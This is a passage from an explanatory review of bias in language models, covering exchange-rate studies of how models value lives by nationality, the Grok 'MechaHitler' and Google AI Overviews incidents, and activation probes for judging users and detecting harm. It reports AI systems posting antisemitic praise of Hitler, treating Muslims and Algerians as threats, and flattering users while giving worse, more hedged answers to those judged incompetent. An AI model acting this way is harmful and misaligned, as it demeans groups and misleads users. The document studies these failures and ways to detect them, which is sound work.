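A critic who reran the team's code objected that the original question leaves out what happens to the people in the other option. A model could interpret it as asking which of two pieces of news is more welcome. In one run, GPT-4o mini chose a gift of $30 over saving a stranger's life 68% of the time. Its explanation cited the practical benefit of the money, with no indication that taking it would mean letting the stranger die.

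A model could prefer hearing that a Nigerian has survived malaria to hearing the same about an American without valuing Americans any less, even though the preference can look sinister. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so news of a survivor there is simply good, but news of an American survivor is partly bad because it suggests an outbreak.

The critic then rewrote the options so that each also said who would die. The gaps shrank sharply:

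| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The team replied that it had meant to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline, and that an option mentioning deaths describes a different state and so should have a different utility. It said that adding "who would otherwise die" had barely changed the size of the rates, and that the malaria problem didn't arise because people die of terminal illness in every country. In the team's own runs, GPT-4o mini chose the life over the $30 more than 95% of the time.

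The last reply weakens the $30 example, but the objection doesn't depend on that example. The critic's response is harder to answer. If the prompt had already made clear that saving one group meant losing the other, saying so explicitly should not have cut the rate from 6.2 to 1.7. The groups stayed in the same order after the change, which is some evidence of a real leaning, but the result became famous for the size of the rate, which was much smaller after the change.

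### Always choosing A

The order of the options has a large effect on individual answers. When the critic swapped the options in the $30 question, GPT-4o mini chose the life with near certainty. Mazeika and colleagues argue that picking the same letter in both orders indicates indifference when a model is forced to choose. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns a fixed "A" into a 50–50 split, and across many models this averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fit.

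This is a good answer to the objection that position bias creates the ranking, because a bias towards the letter A helps both groups equally once each has appeared first. It also implies that models are indifferent between many of the pairs, which a rate of ten to one does not show.

All these answers were also snap judgements, since the model had to reply with a single letter. The team said in the same exchange that letting a model reason first brings the rates much closer to 1, and compared the two sets of values to people's quick and considered reactions. Some readers thought this resolved the concern, since a system trusted with decisions about lives would surely reason first. Others replied that urgent uses, such as medicine or war, might favour quick answers. Systems that label or rank large numbers of people also often skip reasoning to save money, so snap judgements are still worth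 measuring.

### Adding a neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the hierarchy depends on forcing a choice. They had GPT-4o rate its preference between every pair of the same eleven countries, in both directions, on two scales. One had five points, with "No preference" in the middle, and the other had four points, without that option. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale, but again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale.

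They conclude that such answers result largely from how researchers ask. Other experiments in the study support this. In a survey of opinions on public issues, reversing the order of the answer options often shifted models' answers by more than countries typically differ in human surveys. When models rated job applicants' cover letters, asking them for reasons first sometimes changed which cultural style they preferred.

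But a model that gives a neutral answer may still have a leaning. "No preference" is the obviously acceptable reply to a question about whose life is worth more, and training teaches models to give acceptable replies. In the story audits, some models rejected stereotypes when asked about them but still wrote them into stories. GPT-4o treats the countries equally on the five-point scale, which has a neutral option, but the four-point scale removes that option and shows which way the model leans.

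Some real decisions have no middle option. In one scenario from *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.2 must choose between two areas in an evacuation with too few buses. Only the areas' names, such as Country Club Heights, suggest how rich the residents are. A forced choice is the relevant test for an evacuation, but a scale with a midpoint is closer to what users would see when a chatbot answers a question about the worth of nations.

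### The same question inside a task

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their utilities stayed consistent when they translated the prompt into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels or inserted long stretches of unrelated computer code. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. They could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering. The 50 outcomes they chose between included averted deaths in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and changes to the AI itself.

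The broad ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.96. Exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This factor was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive of the five models.

These rates are ratios of utilities, not numbers of lives, and the median covers every kind of pair, so it would be wrong to multiply the ten-to-one rate by 2.47. The correlation of 0.96 is also weak evidence about nationality, because much of it comes from easy comparisons, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease against a debt. Among the outcomes about human life, the average correlation was 0.88, and for Qwen it fell to 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most. The order in which models rank people from different regions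 is therefore one of the less stable parts of the ranking.

Context also affected the comparison between humans and AI. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. An audit that used only the bare question, with no task, would have missed this. The bare question is not a neutral baseline. In a separate test of which countries the models thought had better culture or "vibes", all five models leaned further towards rich countries when asked the bare question than they did on average across contexts.

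### From a ranking to conduct

The forced choices don't test whether a model that "trades" ten Americans for one Japanese person would apply that rate when it compares charities or advises on a war. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the rankings act as motives. They told models that a piece of writing was an entry in a competition, and that the sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking, and could be saving people of a given nationality or religion. Other models then compared a piece written for a top-third outcome with one written for a bottom-third outcome, without knowing which was which.

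Pieces written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which chance could easily explain. The test could detect changes in effort, since pieces written after a plain appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time. Models also did worse work when the money would go to a harmful cause, but their rankings of lives had no such effect.

A model might still apply its ranking when its task is to allocate something. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task earns a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives the money, which is harder to reconcile with the writing experiment. The evidence that preferences carry over into behaviour is strongest for advice about who should get help, which is also the behaviour that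 matters most for unequal treatment.

### Which groups models credit with rights

Questions about human rights, like those Javed and colleagues asked about ethnic groups, don't force a choice between groups. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, such as refugees, deaf people and Norwegians, to make 8,094 claims. Four open-weight models judged each claim true or false. A model erred if it denied a group a right or agreed that a group suffers an abuse such as slavery.

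Models without chat training erred on 11.97% of the claims, and their chat versions on 9.85%, so chat training helped little. Errors fell considerably when the claims said that a group "should have" a right instead of "has" it. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias. A simpler explanation is that the "has" wording is ambiguous. "Homeless people are equal before the law" can be a statement of principle or a description of how courts behave, and a model that calls it false may be describing an injustice. The "should" version removes that ambiguity and is better evidence of a model's values.

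The team then had each model label all the claims itself, without human answers. A search procedure called Internal Coherence Maximization repeatedly changes the labels to find a set in which each label is easy to predict from the others and none contradict each other. Errors fell to 4.1%, with the smallest gains for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. The method itself may explain part of the improvement, because the claims repeat the same rights for 213 groups and the most predictable set of labels will tend to give every group the same answer. This is useful for correcting errors, but it would also spread a wrong answer across the groups.

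### Agents that favour other agents

People favour their own group even when a researcher assigns the groups at random. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran the classic experiment on this effect with 64 agents, language models set up to act over many steps with a profile and a memory. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Columns at one end favoured the first recipient over the second, and the middle columns were roughly fair.

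When every participant was an agent, the agents gave more to members of their own group, although the groups were arbitrary. When the researchers said that the other group was entirely human, the bias disappeared and choices returned to the middle. The bias could come back when the agents doubted that the others were human.

Wang and colleagues infer that the models absorbed group favouritism from human text, along with a separate norm of treating humans fairly that applies only when a model believes it is dealing with a human. The results fit that account, but they could also arise if the models recognised a famous psychology experiment and reproduced its textbook result, except when the mention of humans made the case less familiar. Under either explanation, the agents did not rank humans below machines by default. The practical risk is in settings where an agent can't tell whether it is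 dealing with a human or a machine, such as an online negotiation.

### Training towards a citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to represent the public. They simulated the assembly with a language model.

1. They drew profiles from US census data, with details such as age, ethnicity, occupation and income, and assigned each profile to the Democrats or the Republicans with equal probability.
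2. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B played six of these citizens, and each cast a vote for one of the two outcomes.
3. The share of votes became the target p. If four of the six chose the first outcome, p was 0.67.
4. They fine-tuned the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 questions so that its probabilities matched these shares. For each question, training minimised

−p log P(first) − (1 − p) log P(second)

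plus a penalty for changing the model's activations on ordinary text, meant to preserve its other abilities.

On 2,550 new questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its views on US policy also moved away from the left-leaning cluster of most models. In open-ended questions, it named the outcome with its own highest utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%, so the modest link between its preferences and its free answers mostly remained.

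The result shows that fine-tuning can change many forced-choice answers at once. The new questions were new pairings from the same pool of 373 outcomes, so they were a fairly easy test of whether the change generalises. The paper reports no new exchange rates between lives, so it doesn't show that the training fixed the inequality that motivated it.

The choice of target is also open to question. The simulated citizens voted without discussing anything, although discussion is the main reason for holding an assembly. A language model produced their votes, and it may have the same leanings as the model being trained. Even an accurate simulation of an American assembly might put American lives first, and a model trained to agree with it would then replace one ranking of lives with another. If the aim is equal regard, developers could set p to 0.5 whenever two options differ only in the group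 they name, without a vote.

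## Incidents in deployed chatbots and search

Audits test only what researchers think to ask. Once a model is in a public product, users type things that no auditor tried, and the model works with instructions, search results and filters that most audits leave out. A public failure can reveal a previously unknown problem, but not how common it is. Its value depends on who located the cause, what evidence they had, and what the company then changed.

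### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to users in public on the social network X. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Over that weekend, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI added instructions to the system prompt for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if these were well substantiated, and to assume that media viewpoints were biased.

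On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic stereotypes about a user's surname, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. In one reply, it endorsed rounding people up into camps (Maginative, 2025). By the afternoon it had stopped answering in text. xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, which amounts to an output filter.

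A fuller explanation followed on 12 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update had brought some outdated instructions back into use, and it stayed live for 16 hours. xAI blamed three lines in particular:

- One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending the politically correct.
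- Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering.
- The last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

xAI blamed different lines from the ones Michigan Public had reported. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found that the updated prompt still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as empirical evidence supported them, so xAI apparently did not think this instruction had caused the trouble.

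Two months earlier, in May 2025, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI also blamed that incident on the system prompt, which it said had been changed without authorisation, and then made the prompt public.

### The instructions or the model

In the July statement, which appears in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts*, xAI blamed code upstream of the bot and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". On the same day, Musk wrote that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the trained model without the product's instructions. Musk promised that the next foundation model would be much better.

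These statements are compatible because they answer different questions. xAI explained why Grok's behaviour changed overnight. If only the instructions changed, the weights can't explain the timing. Musk explained why the model was able to write such things and why better instructions didn't reliably stop it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, combined the two explanations when he told NPR that language models first learn from unfiltered online text, and that the new instructions seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it.

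xAI said it had found the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers delete one line, replay the same posts and check whether the hateful replies stop. This is a good way to find out which instruction matters. But if every run uses the same weights, the method can't show that the weights played no part, and the passages that Engadget quotes don't give any counts. Musk's evidence is weaker still. It consists of a few hours of trial and error, reported by someone with a new model to promote. Musk was also complaining about more than antisemitism, having written that it was hard to avoid both "MechaHitler" and left-wing answers.

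A replay with two models could separate the explanations. xAI would take the posts that Grok answered on 8 July and run each one many times, with and without the three lines, on Grok and on a model trained on different data. These invented figures show one possible result:

| Share of replies that are hateful | Without the three lines | With the three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0.01% | 2% |
| Model trained on different data | 0.01% | 0.02% |

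Here the instructions make Grok 200 times as likely to write something hateful but barely affect the other model, so the outburst required both the instructions and something in Grok's weights. If the other model also wrote something hateful 2% of the time with the instructions, they would be enough to corrupt any similar model, and Grok's training would not be needed to explain the outburst. If Grok's rate were already 2% without the instructions, xAI's diagnosis would be wrong.

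Even the result in the table would not prove Musk right about the training data. Two companies' models also differ in their fine-tuning and in the feedback they received, so the comparison could show that the problem lies in the weights, but not which stage of training caused it. Grok may have learned a hostile persona from its training text, which the instructions then brought out. To test Musk's claim directly, xAI would have to train two versions of Grok that differed only in whether their training data included the "garbage", which would be very expensive.

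The replay should also vary the thread. If Grok were hateful only in hostile threads, the text it was reading would be a necessary part of the cause. Musk had said on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", and users did goad it. But according to KnowTechie, the historian Angus Johnston pointed to cases where Grok started the hateful content without provocation. Those cases are a strong objection to Musk's remark but a weaker one to xAI's account. An instruction to match the tone of a post can't explain hatred in reply to a harmless one, but an instruction not to fear giving offence might.

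### A meme that came back through search

xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after the outburst, and its failures had a different cause. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its answer. When users asked for its opinion on a topic, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the company's account of both faults.

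In the surname case, jokes and news stories about the first incident caused the second, and taking down Grok's posts could not remove those jokes and stories. Asking Grok the same question with search switched off would test this diagnosis. xAI tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt. The programmer Simon Willison picked out a new line telling Grok to base its responses on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of past versions of Grok, Musk or xAI. The meme stayed on the web, so the fix works only as long as the model follows the instruction.

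### Alone with an Algerian

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google's models write above the links in its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) says they have over two billion users. In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that when people typed that they were alone with a member of a particular group, the summaries varied greatly depending on the group. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) confirmed this on 20 August. The information-retrieval researcher Mitra got a warning for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu" (*Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, 2026). *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) and Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* make further comparisons.

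| Group in the search | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| African | If you feel unsafe, lock the door and call emergency services | Tangermann and Christian |
| Briton | Make a cup of tea | Hajdari |
| Algerian | Do you feel in danger? Police and text-alert numbers | Hajdari |
| Italian | Charm and animated conversation | Hajdari |
| Muslim | If you feel unsafe, leave the area or call 911 | Islam Channel |
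| Israeli | An individual, just like anyone else | Islam Channel |
| Haitian | Origin makes no difference | Hajdari |

Searches about Indians and Pakistanis also produced emergency numbers. The warnings contain no insults, and most apply only if the user feels unsafe, so a toxicity filter would have little to flag. They demean people only by comparison, because the answers present an Algerian as a possible threat and an Italian as good company.

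Google replied on X that these results were not what they should be and that it was working on improvements. It added that results varied a lot between searches and that the warnings were not unique to any one group. Drecksler (2026) reports in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* that the company also told Futurism, which published Tangermann and Christian's report, that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag.

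The behaviour changed within days, but not for all searches at once. Drecksler reports that searches about nationalities began returning neutral results after Futurism contacted Google, but a search about being alone with someone from Virginia Beach still produced the warning. A French comedian posted the comparison of an Italian and an Algerian on 23 August. Hajdari reports that by 26 August HuffPost was getting generic replies or requests for more context.

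The Virginia Beach result suggests that Google had changed how the system handled nationalities and left the flag in place. New web pages may also have helped. Islam Channel found that the later answer about Muslims mentioned the controversy, so the search had probably begun to retrieve news coverage of it. If so, part of the improvement came from that coverage and might not extend to groups it didn't mention.

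### Three candidate causes

Google has published no detailed diagnosis, so each of the following causes is only a candidate, and more than one may have contributed.

The system may have misread the query. It answered as if the user were describing an emergency, but someone who types "I'm alone with a Norwegian" into a search box could be looking for a joke or a film title. It had made similar mistakes before. Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* (2026) describes AI Overviews failing in May when people searched for words such as "disregard", which the system apparently treated as commands. Mehta's *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (2026) describes a user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got a reply that seemed to treat it as flirting.

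This fits Google's remark about the safety flag, and the Virginia Beach case is good evidence that the flag could fire without a foreign nationality in the search. But the search about the Briton also included "alone". A flag that responds only to that word would explain why warnings appeared, but not why they differed between groups, which was the complaint. Something else has to vary with the group. For example, if the flag fires at a score of 0.6 and "alone" contributes 0.5, a group name that adds 0.2 triggers a warning and one that adds nothing does not, so the unequal treatment comes from the group name.

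The difference may instead have come from the retrieved pages. Few web pages discuss being alone with a Norwegian, so the search returns loosely related ones, perhaps travel advice for one country and crime reports for another. Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's account of earlier failures in 2024, describes this weakness. The summaries had repeated satire and forum jokes on subjects with little serious coverage. Google also blamed retrieval in July 2026, after people noticed that AI Overviews answered differently when asked whether it was acceptable to want only a white doctor or only a black one. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the answer was "picking up particular web pages". Google noted that its chatbot, Gemini, did not give that answer when asked directly, which is some evidence that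 the search product was responsible and not the model.

For the August warnings, however, the same comparison suggests that Google's search product was not the whole cause. The French outlet Next, whose results Hajdari reports, tried similar prompts on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude outside Google's search page. All three answered more favourably about Western nationalities than about several African ones, to varying degrees, and all three presented Romani people as dangerous. The third possible cause is therefore the models' own associations. Next's results are the best public evidence that the search product was not solely responsible, but they are not conclusive, because chatbots can also search the web, and ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers only when Next rephrased the statement as a question.

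Google could tell the candidates apart by replaying logged searches and subtracting the share of answers with a warning for Italians from the share for Algerians.

1. Run each search a few hundred times with its original pages and instructions, to measure the gap.
2. Give both searches the same pages, with only the nationality changed. If the gap closes, the pages were responsible.
3. Restore the original pages and replace "alone" with "having lunch". If the warnings stop for everyone, the flag was necessary for them, but the gap still needs an explanation.
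4. Run the model with no pages and no product instructions. Any gap that remains comes from the weights.

Outsiders can reword a search and read the pages cited in the answer, but they can't keep those pages the same from one search to the next. The citations also don't fully show where an answer came from, since *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in the summaries.

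### From screenshots to rates

Repeating a search can produce a different AI Overview. In Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search is failing kids*, testers who repeated one history question got materially different answers 43% of the time. A pair of screenshots can therefore differ even if there is no bias. Suppose half of all answers contain a warning, whatever the nationality, and 1,000 people each search once for an Italian and once for an Algerian. About 500 will see no difference, and 250 will see a warning only for the Italian. The other 250 will see a warning only for the Algerian, and they have the most reason to post what they found.

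Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Tangermann and Christian, Mitra and Next each ran their own comparisons and found less favourable treatment of non-Western or Muslim people. But none of the reports gives a rate. A hundred searches per nationality would have been enough to establish a gap of 20 percentage points.

The number of people affected is just as hard to estimate. Grok's replies were public, so people who had never used it could see them. Before the August story spread, probably very few people had typed into Google that they were alone with an Algerian, and afterwards most of those who did were testing it. Even so, the incident exposed a fault that the audits described earlier were not designed to find, since none of them gave a model a bare statement about being alone with someone. In the dialect studies, models described a group favourably when the prompt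 named it, but here the searches named the group and some of the answers still treated its members as a danger.

The companies themselves supplied most of the explanations, and nearly all of these placed the fault outside the model's weights. xAI blamed its instructions twice and a meme once, while Google blamed web pages in July and a word in the query in August. Some or all of these explanations may be correct, but they also identify parts of a product that a company can change quickly. A fault in the weights may require new training and affect every other product built on the same model. The exception is Musk's remark about the foundation model, which he made while promising a better one. xAI has published its prompts, so outsiders can try the instructions on other models. To check a diagnosis properly, they would also need the full input behind each bad answer, including the thread or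 retrieved pages, and the number of times the company reran it to reach its conclusion.

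## Reading judgements from a model's internal activations

xAI replayed a bad answer with one line of the prompt deleted, a test that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the weights can also record the model's activations. If these shift towards "not very capable" whenever an application lists Harnwick's secondary school, a researcher might detect the shift before the model writes anything, even if its comment is polite.

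### Two ways to find a direction

At each layer, a token's activation is a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Most work in this area relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so that the activations of texts that express the concept more strongly lie further along that direction.

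To train a linear probe, researchers collect labelled texts, such as demeaning ones (y = 1) and respectful ones (y = 0), run each through the model and record its activation h at one layer. The probe has the same form as the final step of a toxicity classifier:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts b and the direction vector w to minimise the average of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), and leaves the language model unchanged.

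The difference-of-means method skips the training. If m₊ is the average activation of the demeaning texts and m₋ that of the respectful ones, the direction is

d = (m₊ − m₋) / |m₊ − m₋|

and a new text's score is h·d. An example with two-dimensional activations shows how the methods can disagree.

| Text | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning A | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
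| Demeaning B | (4, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| Respectful A | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Respectful B | (2, 3) | 2 | −1 |

The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so the difference of means points along (1, 0), which gives demeaning text A and respectful text B the same score. A probe trained on these four points points along (1, −1), which separates the two groups perfectly. With w = (3, −3) and b = 0, p is about 95% for both demeaning texts and 5% for both respectful ones. Suppose the second number measures how informal a text is, and informality also raises the first number. The probe then subtracts the effect of informality from the first number, which the difference of means can't do because the two groups are equally informal on average.

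In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) found a similar disagreement in a real model. They tested four small models on two sets of social media posts, some of them about self-harm. Gemma-3-4B had one of the two most accurate probes on both sets, but the weakest separation along its difference-of-means direction. On one set, its average scores for the two groups of posts were 0.71 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.95 to 1.26 for the other models. Gemma-3-4B's signal was probably spread over many dimensions.

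Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction of either kind to its activations.

### What a sparse autoencoder adds

A probe finds only what its labels describe, so someone who never thought of labelling texts for docility won't find docility. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates every activation as a combination of a few of them:

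ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here c is a constant, and most of the strengths f_i are zero for any one text. Training commonly minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ f_i, where the f_i are never negative. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts on which its strength is highest. OpenAI identified a "toxic persona" feature this way.

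Features can be difficult to name, and the list of features can have gaps. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) mention both problems in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Failing to find a feature for contempt therefore doesn't show that the model has no contemptuous associations.

Researchers turned to these networks because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that the field misread this evidence and that people can understand most neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons as detectors. The neurons needed no labelled examples and generally found harmful text better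 than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. A probe is still the better choice for anyone who has labels and knows what to look for.

### First impressions of a user

*Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) comes closest to reading a model's judgement of a person from its activations. It tests whether the activations of three small language models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B) contain something like a first impression of the user, measured by the warmth and competence scales of the stereotype content model.

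Nobody knows a model's true impression of a user, so there were no labels to train on. Deas and McKeown got around this by having each model write messages from users with specified traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They used 131 words for high or low warmth and 104 for high or low competence. Each model wrote ten messages for every word alone and for every pairing of a warmth word with a competence word, in both orders, which gave 274,830 messages per model. Llama 3.1 8B's message from a caring but unintelligent user asked for help with a new laptop in badly misspelled English, and its message from a vicious and lethargic user complained that talking to the chatbot was pointless.

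Four language-technology researchers then compared pairs of messages without seeing the traits. Their choices agreed fairly well with the original instructions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence. The models therefore portray cold or incompetent writers much as these readers would expect.

Next, Deas and McKeown fed each message back to the model that had written it and trained probes on every layer to recover the trait. The best probes were right about 80–90% of the time for warmth and 75–85% for competence. Accuracy peaked around the middle of the network or earlier. At most layers, the probes were also more accurate than a classifier that only counted words.

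Asking the models directly worked much less well. In one version, the user sent the message and then asked, "What is your impression of me?" In the other, the question was about the author of a text. The model had to choose between warm and cold, or between competent and incompetent, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Warmth of "me" | Warmth of the author | Competence of "me" | Competence of the author |
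|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.7% | 61.5% | 51.8% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 80.8% | 51.9% | 65.1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 47.7% | 74.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

When the question was about the user, the models did little better than guessing because they strongly favoured the flattering answer. Versions without chat training were also inconsistent but didn't always lean towards flattery, so chat training may have introduced this bias. An auditor who relied on asking the models would conclude that they judge nearly everyone favourably.

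The comparison somewhat favours the probes, which were trained on many thousands of labelled messages, while the models got no examples. Each label records a trait from the writing instruction, so an accurate probe shows that the model associates certain ways of writing with coldness or incompetence. It doesn't show that the model rates every new user on these scales, and Deas and McKeown call "impression" an analogy.

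### Worse answers and more hedging

To find out whether the impressions matter, Deas and McKeown applied the probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations. They had a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, rate each answer from 1 to 9, then estimated how the ratings varied with the probes' outputs, holding the lengths of the message and the answer constant.

Raising the warmth probability from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.6 to 2.9, depending on the model, and doing the same for competence multiplied them by 1.4 to 2.5. The expected number of hedging and other vague terms was 50% to 69% lower for a message that the probe scored as fully competent than for one it scored as fully incompetent. Warmth had no consistent relation to hedging.

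People whose messages score as incompetent on the probe therefore tend to get worse and more hesitant answers. The messages themselves could explain this, because a garbled question is harder to answer well and some hedging is sensible when it isn't clear what the user wants. Length is a weak control for this, and asking the same question in several styles would be a stronger one.

The dialect experiment is closer to this design because it used matched texts in African American English and standard English. The probes scored the African American English versions as significantly less competent and, to a lesser extent, less warm. In a separate sample of unmatched tweets, the competence and warmth scores from Llama 3.1 8B tended to be lower the more strongly a tweet resembled African American English (correlations of −0.52 and −0.32). Hofmann et al. and Törnberg found the same bias in what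 models write, and here it appears in the activations before the model writes an answer.

The probes may be responding partly to informality. When the models wrote as incompetent users, they used more casual words, such as "gonna", some of which are also common in African American English. Speakers of the dialect would be at a disadvantage either way. To show that the dialect itself lowers the score, researchers would have to compare it with equally casual standard English, much as Hofmann and colleagues compared it with Appalachian English.

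### Fifty-five kinds of harm, almost one direction

A probe for contempt towards a group would be more useful if hate had a different direction from other kinds of harm. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes on Llama 3.1 8B for 55 kinds of harmful request, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They used ten prompts of each kind and ten harmless instructions. On held-out data from the same sources, the probes were right 90% of the time on average.

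The team then stacked the 55 vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular lines. The effective rank is the smallest K for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

K was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. It would be 53 if the 55 vectors were the same length and all at right angles to one another.

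The vector for racial hate therefore points in almost the same direction as the one for employment scams. The words that the racial-hate probe scored highest at one layer included "quantify", "wants", "within" and "terrorism", and only the last was obviously connected with violence or hatred.

This is good evidence that the racial-hate probe detects little that is specific to race, but weaker evidence that the model itself fails to distinguish hate from fraud. Every probe had to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions, and all 55 could have done so using one general difference between the two. The distinctions could also lie in the small remainder that the main line leaves out. One could look for a direction for hate or discrimination by training a probe to separate those prompts from other harmful ones. Saffari and colleagues' harder test similarly compared dehumanising posts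 with other hateful posts.

### Activation-based detectors against guard models

A general signal for harm is still useful for filtering. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector called SIREN that uses an ordinary language model's activations instead of a verdict generated by a guard model.

1. Run the text through the model and average each layer's activations over all tokens.
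2. Train a probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and keep the neurons with the largest weights.
3. Multiply each layer's neurons by α = (F − F_min) / (F_max − F_min), where F is the F1 of that layer's probe on validation data, and F_min and F_max are the lowest and highest values for any layer.
4. Pass the selected neurons from all layers to a small network, which decides whether the text is harmful.

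The team compared SIREN with guard models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same underlying models. These are the average F1 scores on seven benchmarks:

| Underlying model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

On the 4-billion-parameter model, SIREN trains only 14 million weights. It needs a single pass through the model, which the team estimates takes about a quarter of the compute a guard model uses to generate its verdict. Probes on single layers of the same model peaked at about 79, with the middle layers doing best, so combining layers accounts for much of SIREN's accuracy.

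SIREN had an advantage because it trained on examples from the same seven benchmarks and could learn the criteria used to label each one, while the guard models came with their own policies. But SIREN also outperformed the guard models on a benchmark it had not trained on, which consists of reasoning that other models wrote in response to harmful prompts. Its lead on that benchmark averaged 11.2 points for the 8B models.

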